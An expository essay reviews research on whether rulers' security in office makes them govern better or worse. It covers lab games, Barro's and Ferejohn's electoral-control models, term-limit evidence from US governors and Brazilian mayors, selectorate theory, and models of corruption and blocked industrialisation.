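Bad conduct protected some of these leaders, but others had no way to protect themselves. *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (Barclay and Benard, 2013) directly compared two reasons for losing a position, using a game played for real money.

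Groups of three played for many rounds. In each round, one player held a privileged position and received 80 lab dollars, while the other two received 50 each (ten lab dollars were worth one US dollar). Players could contribute to a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Each round also carried a different risk that the group would fail and everyone would lose their earnings from that round and the previous one. Every dollar in the fund reduced this risk by half a percentage point. Before contributing, players saw only an announced risk, which any of them could pay to raise or lower. Each dollar spent this way moved the announced risk by five percentage points and left the real risk unchanged.

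In the contestable version, the privileged player lost the position if the other two together kept more money than he did. He could protect himself by contributing little and frightening the others into contributing a lot. In a first study with 66 people, privileged players spent an average of 2 lab dollars a round exaggerating the threat. This raised the announced risk by about 10 points, and each rival put about 1.55 more into the fund, leaving the two with about 3.10 less between them.

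In a second study, 96 new people played both the contestable version and one in which the computer took the position away at random. The computer did this as often as rivals had succeeded in the first study, in about 60 percent of the rounds where the group survived. Privileged players exaggerated the threat in both versions, spending 1.85 lab dollars a round when rivals could displace them and 1.33 when only chance could. Groups did worse under competition than in the random version. Players contributed 38 percent of their money instead of 50, and groups failed in 24 percent of rounds instead of 15.

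Insecurity did less harm when a privileged player's conduct had no effect on his chances of staying than when selfishness improved them. When the computer decided, he could not improve his chances by keeping his money, so he had less reason to keep it. When rivals decided, generosity lowered his chances. No version guaranteed that the privileged player would stay, so the game cannot show whether a secure player would have behaved better than the players in either case.

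The table applies the same test to the other experiments by asking what leaders could have done to keep their position.

| Experiment | How the leader might lose the position | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Maner and Mead, unstable leaders | The experimenters might reassign roles, depending on everyone's performance | Unclear: outperforming the expert, or perhaps leading the group well |
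| Mooijman, student game | Random change | Nothing |
| Mooijman and colleagues, sales scenario | Transfer under a productivity initiative | Nothing in the story |
| Wisse and colleagues, marketing scenario | Subordinates were trying to take the job | Nothing in the story |
| Barclay and Benard, contestable version | Rivals kept more money | Keeping money and frightening rivals |
| Barclay and Benard, random version | Random change | Nothing |

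Maner and Mead's set-up is the hardest to classify. The leaders knew that performance mattered, but the experimenters did not explain whose performance or who would decide. A leader who expected to keep his place if the group succeeded had reason to use the expert, but one who expected to lose it to whoever looked best had reason to hide the expert. The results suggest that domineering leaders saw it the second way. No one was going to find out that a leader had withheld clues and judge him for it.

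Leaders in these experiments were never told that they would keep the position if they treated the group well and lose it if they did not. The results therefore apply better to somebody like Amin, who could not make himself safe by ruling well, than to a first-term Brazilian mayor. An experiment on the mayor's situation would let the group see which clues the leader had withheld and then vote on whether to keep him. The findings so far give no reason to expect that leaders would withhold clues under that rule, and Zheng and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that they would not.

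The practical advice from Wisse and colleagues fits this reading. They recommend that organisations make leaders feel safer in their positions, for example by following fair procedures in demotions and layoffs. A manager who trusts the procedure has less to fear from a hostile subordinate, but he can still lose his job if he deserves to, so the security they have in mind is at least partly conditional.

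### From students to rulers

The stakes in this research were tiny. Mooijman's students earned 2 euros, Wisse's American supervisors earned a dollar, and participants in Barclay and Benard's first study earned about 14 dollars on average. Leaders who lost their position faced brief disappointment at most, whereas a dictator who falls may lose his freedom or his life. Fear on that scale might produce far more harm than these studies found. Wisse and colleagues also wonder whether people with a lot of power react more strongly to the prospect of losing it, but they have no data on this.

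Differences in who gets power point in the same direction. Chance or a sham test decided who would lead in the laboratory, whereas people outside it compete for power, and the competitors probably include a disproportionate number who badly want it. Maner and Case describe an experiment in which small groups had to agree on the solution to a problem. Members whom the others rated as domineering tended to get their way, as did those whom the others respected. If domineering people often reach the top, the minority of laboratory leaders who behaved badly may be a better guide to how rulers behave than the average volunteer.

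A president who dismisses his best general may lose a war, a far greater loss than the puzzle a student risks by dismissing the best puzzle-builder. Rulers also have advisers, laws and reputations, which a one-hour experiment leaves out. So even if the effect runs in the direction the experiments suggest, it is hard to say how large it would be among real rulers.

Evidence from real rulers could settle some of this, but it is hard to interpret because security and repression affect each other. In Larcom and colleagues' model, fear drives a dictator to repress, and the repression then makes him safer. Someone comparing many such dictators would find the most repressive among the safest, and might wrongly conclude that security makes rulers repressive. The opposite mistake is also possible. Amin's purge set off a mutiny, so an observer might have blamed his violence on insecurity that it had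 helped to cause.

Individual cases have the same problem. Wisse and colleagues suggest that fear of losing power might explain why some heads of state, such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Congo, moved money abroad while their people were poor. But Mobutu ruled for more than thirty years, and he may instead have stolen because nobody could stop him for most of that time. Barclay and Benard cite research with a clearer pattern, in which despots use military force abroad to win support at home when their grip on power is weak, but not when it is strong. But a weak grip may come with an economic crisis or a restless army, either of which could push a ruler towards war for other reasons.

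Long after Mobutu's fall, rebels in Congo's hinterland were taxing the people they controlled, as Olson's stationary bandit does. A military operation by the Congolese state then made this impossible. Because the change was imposed from outside, it makes cause and effect easier to separate. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, found that the rebels began to plunder the people they had previously preferred to tax.

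This fits the argument that a bandit spares his subjects only while he expects to keep collecting from them. It is a stronger test than any of the experiments, because people's livelihoods were at stake and the rebels had real weapons. But the rebels lost their revenue, and they may also have become less sure of surviving, since an army was attacking them. The plunder alone is not enough to tell which loss mattered more. Either way, the state had weakened the rebels' hold enough to end their interest in the villages' prosperity, but not enough to stop them from robbing the villagers.

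When the state negotiated with the rebels instead, plunder did not increase. But Henn and colleagues found that negotiating compromised the state's legitimacy and prompted new rebel groups to emerge. Other armed men may have learned from the talks that controlling a few villages could get them a deal with the government. Negotiation would therefore look like a success to anyone who followed only the original rebels.

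## Does the threat of removal keep the powerful in check?

The army stopped Congo's rebels from collecting taxes regardless of how the rebels had treated the villagers. If voters decide whether to keep an officeholder based on how he treats them, he has a reason to behave. Most arguments for keeping power contestable rely on this incentive. Economists have worked out how much the threat of removal can restrain officeholders, and they find that voters have to give something up to get that restraint.

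### The price of restraint

Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) models a self-interested officeholder. Besides his salary, he can collect what Barro calls political income, for example by overpaying government contractors who return part of the money as campaign contributions, business for his law firm or the promise of a job. Voters can't stop these payments as they happen, but they can set a limit on public spending and refuse to re-elect him if he exceeds it.

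Suppose a politician could take 100 this year, after which voters would certainly remove him. If he takes no more than r a year, they will certainly keep him. His salary matches what he could earn elsewhere, so r is his rent, the extra income he gets from holding office. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, taking r every year forever is worth r/(1 − δ), or 20r. He restrains himself only if 20r is at least 100, so voters must let him take at least 5 a year. If they allow him no rent, he does better to take the 100 and lose office. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, describes this as giving the politician just enough rent to make the threat of dismissal work.

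Barro's officeholder plans to serve a limited number of terms. If each term lasts a year and he has one more to come, he compares 100 now with r now and 100 next year, which is worth 95 to him today. The minimum rent is again 5, and Barro showed that it stays the same however many terms remain, until the last. In his last term he has no re-election to lose, so he takes the 100.

The threat of removal depends on how differently voters treat restraint and theft. Let q be the chance that an officeholder keeps his job if he restrains himself, and m the chance he keeps it if he steals. The lowest rent that will restrain him is then 100(1 − δq)/(1 − δm).

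| Chance of staying after restraint | Chance of staying after theft | Least rent that restrains him |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5 |
| 90% | 0% | 14.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 27.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 100 |

If he has a 90 percent chance of staying whatever he does, no rent below the full 100 will hold him back. His security is unconditional, so he loses no future income by stealing. (Olson's stationary bandit restrains himself in that position because plunder would shrink his later taxes, a motive this model leaves out.)

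Barro also considered how voters could adjust the frequency of elections and the officeholder's salary. More frequent elections help because the punishment comes sooner. If the officeholder could take 100 in every year of a four-year term, voters would have to leave him about 18.5 a year, compared with 5 when elections are yearly. A higher salary helps because it gives him more to lose. In the yearly example, paying him 4 more than he could earn elsewhere cuts the political income he needs from 5 to 1.2. The public then gives him 5.2 in total instead of 5, but it may still save money, because part of every inflated contract is wasted before it reaches him.

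An office that pays more than other jobs also attracts people who will spend money campaigning for it. Barro thought some of this campaigning might inform or entertain the public, but that the rest was a social loss.

### Voters who see only results

Voters in Barro's model know exactly what the officeholder did. In Ferejohn's (1986) *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, the officeholder sees how favourable conditions are, then decides how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is the officeholder's effort *a* multiplied by the conditions *θ*. They re-elect him if the result reaches a target *K*.

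Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, effort a costs the officeholder a, and staying in office is worth 0.8 to him. Reaching the target K takes an effort of K/θ, so he makes exactly that effort if it is at most 0.8 and otherwise makes none. With a target of 0.4, he works whenever θ is at least 0.5, which is half the time, and voters get 0.2 on average. If they raise the target to 0.6, he works only a quarter of the time and their average falls to 0.15. If they lower it to 0.2, he works three-quarters of the time, but the average is again 0.15 because he delivers only 0.2 when he works.

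Even when voters set the best target for reelection, officeholders do only what they need to in good times and give up in bad ones, when the public may need them most. Voters also dismiss half their officeholders, though the replacements are no better. Officeholders believe the threat because voters lose nothing by dismissing them.

In Ferejohn's model, voters have less control when there are only two parties, because the one that loses office returns as soon as the other fails and so has less to fear from defeat. Divisions among voters weaken their control even more. If each voter cares only about his own share of what the government provides, the officeholder needs to satisfy only a bare majority, and he picks the one that asks for the least. Voters he leaves out do better by asking for less, which forces others to ask for less too, until everyone asks for nothing and he does nothing. Voters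 can avoid this by judging him on the country's overall performance, as surveys suggest many do, provided they can agree on a standard.

Ferejohn concluded that the best target stays the same every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on his article, found a flaw in his reasoning. Voters do better with targets that become more lenient over time, because these get more effort out of the officeholder early on, presumably by making the job more worth keeping. So even a voter who cares only about results may have reason to promise a good officeholder more security later.

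A known last term weakens control over an officeholder in earlier terms too. If everyone expects him to take all he can in his last term, voters should refuse to elect him to it. That makes the previous term his last, and the same reasoning applies again. By this logic, Brazil's two-term limit should remove all control over mayors even in their first term. Ferejohn avoided the problem by assuming that nobody knows when the end will come, as with a political party that lasts indefinitely and disciplines its own members. Barro suggested a pension that depends on good conduct, or a party that rewards its retiring officeholders with appointments.

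### Officials who cannot run again

Term limits allow a test of this reasoning because they create officials who have no next election to worry about. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. They used a regression that allows for lasting differences between states and national changes from year to year to test whether policy differs when a governor cannot run again (*Lecture 12 Politicians II*). Taxes and spending changed when the limit applied, if the governor was a Democrat. Besley and Case also found that state income fell in those periods, and the working-paper version reports effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation rules.

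This is good evidence that re-election affects what governors do, but weaker evidence that it makes them govern well. A governor who changes the budget once he no longer needs votes may be careless with public money, or may be doing what he always thought right. The fall in state income suggests that these changes do harm. The difference between the parties is hard to explain, because neither Barro nor Ferejohn gives any reason to expect it.

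Ferraz and Finan's study of Brazilian mayors comes closer to the question because it measures misconduct itself. The gap in misconduct between mayors who could run again and those who could not was wider where the courts were less likely to punish corruption, which makes sense if mayors in their last term still fear prosecution. The gap was also wider where people had less access to information. This is harder to explain, since ill-informed voters should be worse at punishing theft. Perhaps local news also deters mayors who cannot run again, for instance by making prosecution or disgrace more likely.

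Elections can restrain a mayor only if voters act on what they learn. Ferraz and Finan (2006) tested this in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* by comparing towns audited before an election with towns audited afterwards. The government chose the towns at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Publishing the audits before the vote cut an incumbent's chance of re-election by about 20 percent, and by more in towns with a radio station. A later study, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, estimated that 30 percent of audited funds went astray, and that audits reduced corruption in the average municipality by about 567,000 reais a year, nearly 4 percent of the federal money it received.

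First-term and second-term mayors are hard to compare, partly because the second group has already won re-election. They have more experience, and voters have had a chance to remove the worst of them. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, separated these effects from the incentive to win re-election by using differences in American states' term limits for governors. Some states allowed one term, some two, and some any number. Second-term governors who can run again have served as long as those who cannot, so a difference between them reflects the incentive to win the next election. First-term and second-term governors who can all run again face the same incentive, so a difference between them reflects ability and experience.

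Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who couldn't. The same was true of re-elected governors compared with newcomers. In a two-term state these effects work against each other, because the governor who can't run again is also the more experienced one. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* offers this as an explanation for why the effect of term limits had seemed to disappear over time.

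This helps explain why Ferejohn's unravelling does not happen. Voters may expect a mayor to slacken in his last term and still re-elect him, because his first term showed that he was better than the likely alternative. It also means that some of the benefit of contestable power comes from keeping good governors, who gain experience, as well as from removing bad ones.

### What leaders deliver as they settle in

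Most of the world's rulers have never faced voters like those. Leaders often become secure against rivals and uprisings gradually, as supporters who might have deserted them become dependable. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) works out how this growing security should affect government and tests the predictions on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019.

In selectorate theory, every leader needs a winning coalition, the supporters whose backing keeps her in office. It may be a few generals or half the electorate. She keeps its members loyal with public goods, such as security and schools, which everyone enjoys, and with private goods, such as opportunities for corruption, which only the coalition enjoys. She keeps whatever revenue is left.

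A leader on her way to power takes help from anyone who offers it. Afterwards she gradually learns whom she likes and trusts, and replaces the others. Suppose she would want to keep half her original backers, and each year has a 30 percent chance of recognising each of the rest. In her first year, a supporter who doesn't know which group he belongs to has a 15 percent chance of losing his place. If he is still there in the sixth year, the chance is about 4 percent, and in the eleventh it is under 1 percent.

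A supporter who expects to keep his place for as long as the leader rules will accept a smaller reward today than one who may be gone next year, because he would lose more if she fell. The leader cuts rewards, but by less than this loyalty would allow, so she spends less and is also more likely to stay in power.

The public loses more than the coalition does. Public goods please supporters and give everyone else less reason to rebel. Once loyal supporters are ready to suppress a revolt, people are less likely to attempt one, and the leader has less need to use public goods to prevent one. Private goods therefore make up a growing share of what she still provides.

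Melnick and colleagues give the example of Kim Jong-un, who gained power with his uncle's help and ousted him about a year after consolidating it. Fidel Castro replaced six of his 21 original ministers by the end of 1960. Purges like these may show that leaders no longer need the people who brought them to power, rather than that they fear a coup.

To test the model, they measured private goods by experts' ratings of public-sector corruption, and public goods by ratings of how equally people of different political groups could use public services. They added a rating of freedom of assembly, which costs a government almost nothing but helps its opponents organise. Each measure ran from 0 to 1. Their regressions controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes over time, income, population, growth and natural resources. They also included an estimate of the size of the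 winning coalition, on the same scale.

The predictions held, but tenure had small effects. The table compares these effects, in standard deviations of each outcome, with the effect of moving from a fairly small coalition (0.4) to a fairly large one (0.8).

| Outcome | Larger coalition | Leader's tenth year instead of first |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards (all three measures added) | up about 1 | down 0.13 |
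| Public goods | up about 0.4 | down about 0.1 |
| Private share of goods | down about 0.25 | up about 0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | up 1.2 | down about 0.2 |

By this estimate, nine more years in office reduce total rewards by about as much as shrinking the coalition by 0.06 on its scale. The number of people a leader must satisfy matters far more than her time in office. Press restrictions and torture also increased with tenure, although a broader measure of political terror did not clearly change.

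"Total rewards" is an odd measure because it includes corruption. Melnick and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of public goods records whether access is equal, so a country where everyone gets equally poor services can score well. When they used government spending on health, education and defence instead, the results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant.

The more serious doubt is whether individual leaders get worse. A country's long-serving leaders may deliver less than its short-serving ones because power changed them, or because leaders who deliver little and repress more last longer. To distinguish these explanations, Melnick and colleagues repeated the analysis with leader fixed effects, which compare each leader only with herself in other years. The effects on freedom of assembly and torture remained significant, while the other policy effects kept their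 direction but lost significance. Leaders serve about four years on average, so the test has few years to compare for each leader and could easily miss a real decline. Still, the evidence that individual leaders become more repressive is stronger than the evidence that they provide fewer public goods.

The leader in this model thinks only about the current period, so she lacks the foresight that would make Olson's bandit look after his subjects. If long horizons do some good, the data would show only the net effect of that good and the harm from loyal supporters. That might be one reason the effects are small.

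Melnick and colleagues suggest that their results could explain why countries adopt term limits, since each new leader brings a burst of public goods. But term limits also give each leader a last term, in which Brazilian and American evidence suggests she has less reason to behave well. Among American governors, more time in office went with better results as long as they faced another election. Unlike dictators, who stay in power by filling the government with friends, governors have to satisfy voters to get that time.

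### Starting disputes abroad

If settled leaders need to worry less about what people think, they may also take more risks with other countries. The working paper *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) extended the same theory to militarised disputes between states, using monthly records of leaders in 178 countries from 1840 to 2014.

Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the failure at Suez in 1956. Saddam Hussein lost a war over Kuwait in 1991 but stayed in power, because his core supporters remained loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed. In the theory, such failures can bring down both democratic leaders and new autocrats, but an autocrat becomes safer as his supporters grow sure of keeping their places.

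New autocrats and new democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates, but the rates then diverged. The estimates imply that after ten years in office, an autocrat's odds of starting a dispute in a given month are about 1.4 times their initial level, while a democratic leader's are about three-quarters of theirs. For disputes that turned violent, the figures are roughly 1.7 and 0.6. Tenure was less strongly related to being the target of a dispute, as one would expect, since leaders have more control over the disputes they start.

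The rise among autocrats remained when Valenzuela Correa and Smith allowed for lasting differences between countries and for differences between years. The decline among democratic leaders was no longer significant in that analysis for disputes in general, or in a separate analysis of democracies since 1945. They didn't compare each leader only with himself, so the rise among autocrats may simply reflect aggressive autocrats lasting longer. The study also shares an author, a theory and a source of tenure data with *Political Life Cycles*, so its support isn't fully independent.

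Contestability can also encourage leaders to start disputes when they expect to lose office. Suppose a leader keeps office if her popularity is above zero at the end of the year, and a dispute doubles the standard deviation of that popularity from 1 to 2 without changing its expected value. If she expects to end the year at +1, the dispute cuts her chance of surviving from 84 to 69 percent. If she expects to end it at −1, the dispute raises her chance from 16 to 31 percent. Political scientists call taking such a risk "gambling for resurrection." In this example, the threat of removal deters disputes only while the leader is likely to stay in office.

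Valenzuela Correa and Smith could not test this directly, because they had no good measure of how likely each leader thought defeat was. They found that the approach of an election had no consistent effect on whether democratic leaders got into disputes. That could mean elections don't matter here, or that cautious leaders and gamblers cancel each other out.

### Doing what looks right

Voters would condemn a mayor for stealing if they knew about it, but in many decisions they don't know which choice is right. An official who wants to keep his job may then choose what voters expect instead of what he knows to be better. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of pandering in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004).

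In their model, a decision has two possible answers, and the public thinks one is more likely to be right. The official knows which one is right but may not share the public's interests. Voters have to decide whether to keep him before they learn how the decision turned out. If he values office enough, he gives the popular answer even when he knows it is wrong. Voters then learn nothing about him from his decision, because good and bad officials act alike.

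Suppose the popular answer is right 60 percent of the time and 80 percent of officials share the public's interests. An official who panders is then right 60 percent of the time, while one whom nobody can remove is right 80 percent of the time on average. If the popular answer is instead right 90 percent of the time and only 55 percent of officials share the public's interests, pandering gives much better results. Maskin and Tirole concluded that officials whom voters cannot remove do best where the public is poorly informed, finding out the right answer is costly, and results take a long time to appear. Technical questions often fit this description, but embezzlement fits it less well once auditors have published their findings.

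*Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, by Smart and Sturm, uses a similar argument to defend term limits. A limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide their real preferences. Voters can then see what politicians want and vote out those who don't share their preferences. Under some conditions, this makes a two-term limit better for voters than no limit, even though politicians in their last term don't face the threat of losing re-election. This benefit doesn't arise in Barro's model because all officeholders are alike, so voters can't learn which kind they have elected.

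*Accountability and Coercion* (Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon, 2004) examined whether elections affect how judges sentence. Trial judges in Pennsylvania must periodically win a vote to keep their posts. Few voters follow the courts, but a single notorious case can turn them against a judge, and they are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy. In 22,095 criminal cases from the 1990s, judges gave harsher sentences as their elections approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections, or between one and one and a half months per case.

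Even if voters wanted longer sentences all along, and judges were too lenient when no election was near, that would not justify giving two people different sentences for the same crime because their judges were at different points in the electoral calendar. The extra punishment fell on defendants. Most of them, like the voters whom Ferejohn's officeholder leaves out of his majority, could do little to make an official fear losing office.

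## Is there a best amount of security?

Perhaps both arguments are right, each at different levels of security. A ruler who may be gone next month plunders and one whom nobody can remove does as he likes, so the least harm would come from some amount of security in between. Economists have modeled this idea in several ways. They agree that the relationship between security and harm changes direction, but one model puts the least harm in the middle and another puts the most there.

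### Theft when time is short, bribes when it is long

An official can embezzle public money alone and have it at once, but other kinds of corruption need a partner. A firm that pays for a mining concession takes years to earn its money back, so it will offer little to an official who may be gone before mining starts. *Instability and the Incentives for Corruption* (Campante, Chor and Do, 2009) models an incumbent who chooses between embezzling and taking payments from firms.

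The incumbent controls a pool of public resources. Let p be the chance that he and his policies survive from one period to the next. If he embezzles a coin, he gains a coin. If he licenses it to a firm instead, the firm will turn it into F coins if he is still in power, so the firm expects to earn pF. He demands a share σ of that in advance as a bribe, which gives him σpF. He therefore embezzles when p is below 1/(σF) and sells licences when p is above it.

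Whatever he leaves alone grows into the next period's pool. The growth has diminishing returns, measured by a number γ between 0 and 1. When γ is low, leaving more behind adds little. He does best to leave a share pγ of the pool and take the rest, whether he embezzles it or licenses it. His illicit income, as a share of the pool, is 1 − pγ if he embezzles and σpF(1 − pγ) if he sells licences. The table shows these values for σF = 1.5 and γ = 0.4.

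| Chance of survival | Share of the pool he takes | What each coin taken earns him | Illicit income, as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 1 (embezzled) | 92% |
| 40% | 84% | 1 (embezzled) | 84% |
| 60% | 76% | 1 (embezzled) | 76% |
| 80% | 68% | 1.2 (licensed) | 82% |
| 90% | 64% | 1.35 (licensed) | 86% |

The incumbent's income is lowest when his chance of survival is 67 percent. Below that, more security makes him more patient, so he takes less, for much the same reason as in Olson's calculation. Above it, firms pay more for a partner who will last, and this outweighs the effect of his patience, so the curve is U-shaped. It was still U-shaped when Campante and colleagues let the incumbent spend money on schools, soldiers or favours to make himself safer.

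But the U-shape depends on γ. If γ is 0.7 instead of 0.4, resources left alone grow better. As the incumbent becomes more secure, illicit income then falls to 53 percent of the pool, rises to only 54 percent, and falls again to 45 percent when the incumbent is certain to stay, so the most secure incumbent is the least corrupt.

The U-shape describes the incumbent's income, which is different from the public's loss. In the table, the share of the pool he takes falls all the way down the second column. His income rises only because firms pay him more for each coin he diverts. If the aim is to leave more for everyone else, more security is better throughout the model's range. Selling licences to whoever pays the biggest bribe may do other damage that the model doesn't include, such as excluding better firms.

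Brazil and Mexico illustrate corruption under insecure and secure governments. Fernando Collor became president of Brazil in 1990 with a party that held 6.3 percent of the seats in Congress, and many of his appointees expected only a short time in office. Congress impeached him in his third year amid evidence of widespread corruption. Later presidents had firmer support, and corruption seems to have fallen. In Mexico, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held the presidency for 71 years, and executives who won government contracts routinely counted the official's commission among their costs.

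Neither case isolates the effect of security. Brazil also passed a procurement law and made officials disclose their assets in 1993, and later set up an anti-corruption agency, so its officials became more accountable as well as more secure. A Mexican president served one term and could not run again, like a Brazilian mayor in his second term. But the president was secure in other ways. He chose his party's next candidate, and an unwritten rule protected former presidents from prosecution and even criticism, which in effect gave every president an exit guarantee.

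### A minimum at about eight years

To test the U-shape, Campante and colleagues compared countries' corruption scores for 2002 to 2005 with the average tenure of their leaders from 1982 to 2001. Their main score, compiled by Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, combines 31 indices of perceived corruption from 25 organisations. They rescaled it to run from −2.5 to 2.5, with higher numbers meaning more corruption. They calculated average tenure by dividing the 20 years by the number of changes of chief executive plus one, so a country with four changes averages 4 years.

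Across 105 countries, perceived corruption was lowest where chief executives averaged 7.3 years in office, after controlling for income, region, democracy, legal tradition, natural resources and electoral rules. In most other versions of the full analysis, the minimum fell between seven and nine years. Tenure alone explained only about 3 percent of the differences in perceived corruption between countries, though a small share is to be expected when income matters so much.

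The estimates imply that corruption changes little near the bottom of the curve. It is 0.11 points above the minimum where leaders average 4 years in office and 0.03 above it where they average 10, but 0.52 above it at 2 years and 0.31 above it at 20. No country can score between 10 and 20, because the formula gives 10 for one change of leader in two decades and 20 for none. So the evidence that corruption rises with security comes almost entirely from countries that kept the same chief executive for twenty years.

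The result held without the eight countries that most influenced the estimates, and it appeared with two other corruption indices, though less reliably. When the measure was how long parties stayed in power instead of individuals, the point of lowest corruption moved to about 16 years. When the measure was the governing side's share of seats in the legislature, three of nine versions put that point above 100 percent, which is impossible and means that in those versions corruption only fell as the majority grew.

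An incumbent can extract bigger bribes where firms depend on his permission, and the model implies that this matters most when he is secure. To test this, Campante and colleagues used the number of days it takes to start a business legally as a rough measure of that dependence. Corruption was higher where starting a business took longer, and the gap was wider in countries with long-serving leaders. This is better evidence for the bribery half of the argument than the U-shape alone, because a general tendency to see old regimes as corrupt would not obviously produce this pattern.

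They propose letting leaders run for re-election, which discourages embezzlement, but with an eventual term limit, which discourages long-term deals with firms. They note that the minimum, around eight years, is close to the two four-year terms that many countries allow.

This coincidence is weaker support than it looks. Some leaders under an eight-year limit lose office after four years, so the average tenure is well below eight. More importantly, the incumbent in the model has the same chance of surviving every period and never reaches a last term. A term limit creates a last term, and evidence from Brazilian mayors and American governors suggests that officials do worse in it. The model leaves out last-term theft, so it can't show whether the bribes prevented would outweigh it. Even when Mexico limited its presidents to a single term, firms could still make long-term deals with the party.

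### Rulers who are safe only if nothing changes

A ruler can also do harm by preventing improvements. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argued that some nineteenth-century rulers opposed railways and factories, which would have given them more to tax, because they could lose power as a result. In their model, rulers with very little or a great deal of security welcome progress, while those in between may block it.

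Suppose a new technology would raise output by 10 percent. After the ruler decides whether to adopt it, citizens learn the cost of replacing him and do so if it would make them better off. Any newcomer would adopt the technology. The cost of replacing the ruler is random. As a share of output, it averages μ, his incumbency advantage, if he adopts the technology, and a larger amount, say 3μ, if he blocks it. With the distribution that Acemoglu and Robinson assume, he survives with probability ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + 3μ − 0.1 if he blocks, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The 0.1 is subtracted because citizens would gain 10 percent from a newcomer.

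The ruler taxes a fixed share of output, so adopting the technology makes staying in power worth 1.1 times as much. He adopts it if 1.1 times his chance of staying in power with it is at least his chance without it.

| Incumbency advantage μ | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance of survival if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Adopts, since 0.55 is more than 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 70% | Blocks, since 0.66 is less than 0.70 |
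| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | Blocks, since 0.88 is less than 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Adopts, since 1.1 is more than 1 |

In this example the ruler blocks progress whenever μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. The ruler in the third row is certain to keep power as long as nothing changes. His security is conditional in the earlier sense, but it depends on bad conduct.

The harm peaks in the middle because of the assumption that progress makes the ruler easier to replace. If he were equally hard to replace whether or not he adopted the technology, adopting it would always improve his chances of staying in power, and no ruler would block it at any level of security. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons progress might make him easier to replace. First, it may enrich rival groups, as factories enriched the bourgeoisie. Second, a ruler posts his soldiers where he expects trouble, and economic change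 creates trouble in new places. Third, a ruler who has survived under present conditions is probably well suited to them, but he may not be suited to new ones.

The two ends of the curve also differ from those in Campante, Chor and Do's model, where an insecure incumbent steals because he will probably lose power whatever he does. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an insecure ruler delivers because citizens are then more likely to keep him. Their secure ruler has no firms offering him bribes, only Olson's encompassing interest in a richer country. Moderate security is worst in their model and best in Campante, Chor and Do's, but the results are compatible because the models describe different kinds of insecurity and different harms. A moderately secure ruler could take few bribes and still keep out the railways.

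The history fits loosely. Between 1800 and 1860, industrial output per head rose from 16 to 64 in Britain (on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100), but only from 7 to 11 in Austria-Hungary and from 6 to 8 in Russia. The British aristocracy, protected by the House of Lords, did little to promote industry but did not resist it. Austria-Hungary's rulers thought railways would spread revolution. Russia industrialised after losing the Crimean War, and unrest in its cities culminated in the revolution of 1905, so its rulers had been right to fear industry.

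Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative. Nobody measured how entrenched each elite was beforehand, and it is hard to see why the Russian tsar would have seemed less entrenched in 1800 than the British lords. Acemoglu and Robinson's model also allows another explanation. Elites are more likely to block change when power brings them income that progress would not increase, such as feudal dues, and Russian landowners still had serfs when British landowners did not. British landowners also gave up political power gradually, through the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884. They may have tolerated industry because they had little to lose by giving up power, not because they were sure of keeping it.

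### When losing power is not a disaster

The rulers in both models get nothing once they lose power. But a political party or social class usually survives defeat and may return to power, which can reverse the effect of insecurity. In *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011) studied an economy in which several groups take turns in power, and the ruling group divides what everyone produces. In the best outcomes, the division doesn't discourage anyone from working, and each group's consumption stays the same whoever is in power. Such an outcome can last only if the ruling group would rather honour it than seize everything. They found that more of these outcomes can last when power changes hands more often.

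An invented example shows why. Two groups produce 50 each, and the ruling group can either honour a fixed division of the 100 or seize it all. After a seizure nobody trusts a ruler again, so the group out of power produces nothing and gets nothing, while the ruling group lives on its own 50. The table gives the smallest yearly share that would persuade a ruling group to honour the deal, with a discount factor of 0.9. The last column assumes instead that a group that loses power gets nothing from then on, even if it honoured the deal.

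| Yearly chance that power changes hands | Least share if losers keep theirs | Least share if losers get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| 10% | 38.9 | 59.5 |
| 50% | 32.5 | 77.5 |

In the middle column, turnover makes rulers demand less, because a group that expects to lose power soon wants its rivals to honour the deal too. If power almost never changes hands, each group insists on more than half when it rules, so no fixed division can satisfy both. At 10 percent turnover, any division that gives each group at least 38.9 will hold. In the last column, turnover makes rulers demand more, as in Olson's calculation, because the deal is worthless to a group that has lost power.

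The result contradicts the common assumption that a stable ruling group causes fewer distortions. This restraint also differs from the voters' threat in Ferejohn's model, where the prospect of returning to office made parties lazier. Both effects could occur at once, so that parties treat each other well while being careless with the public.

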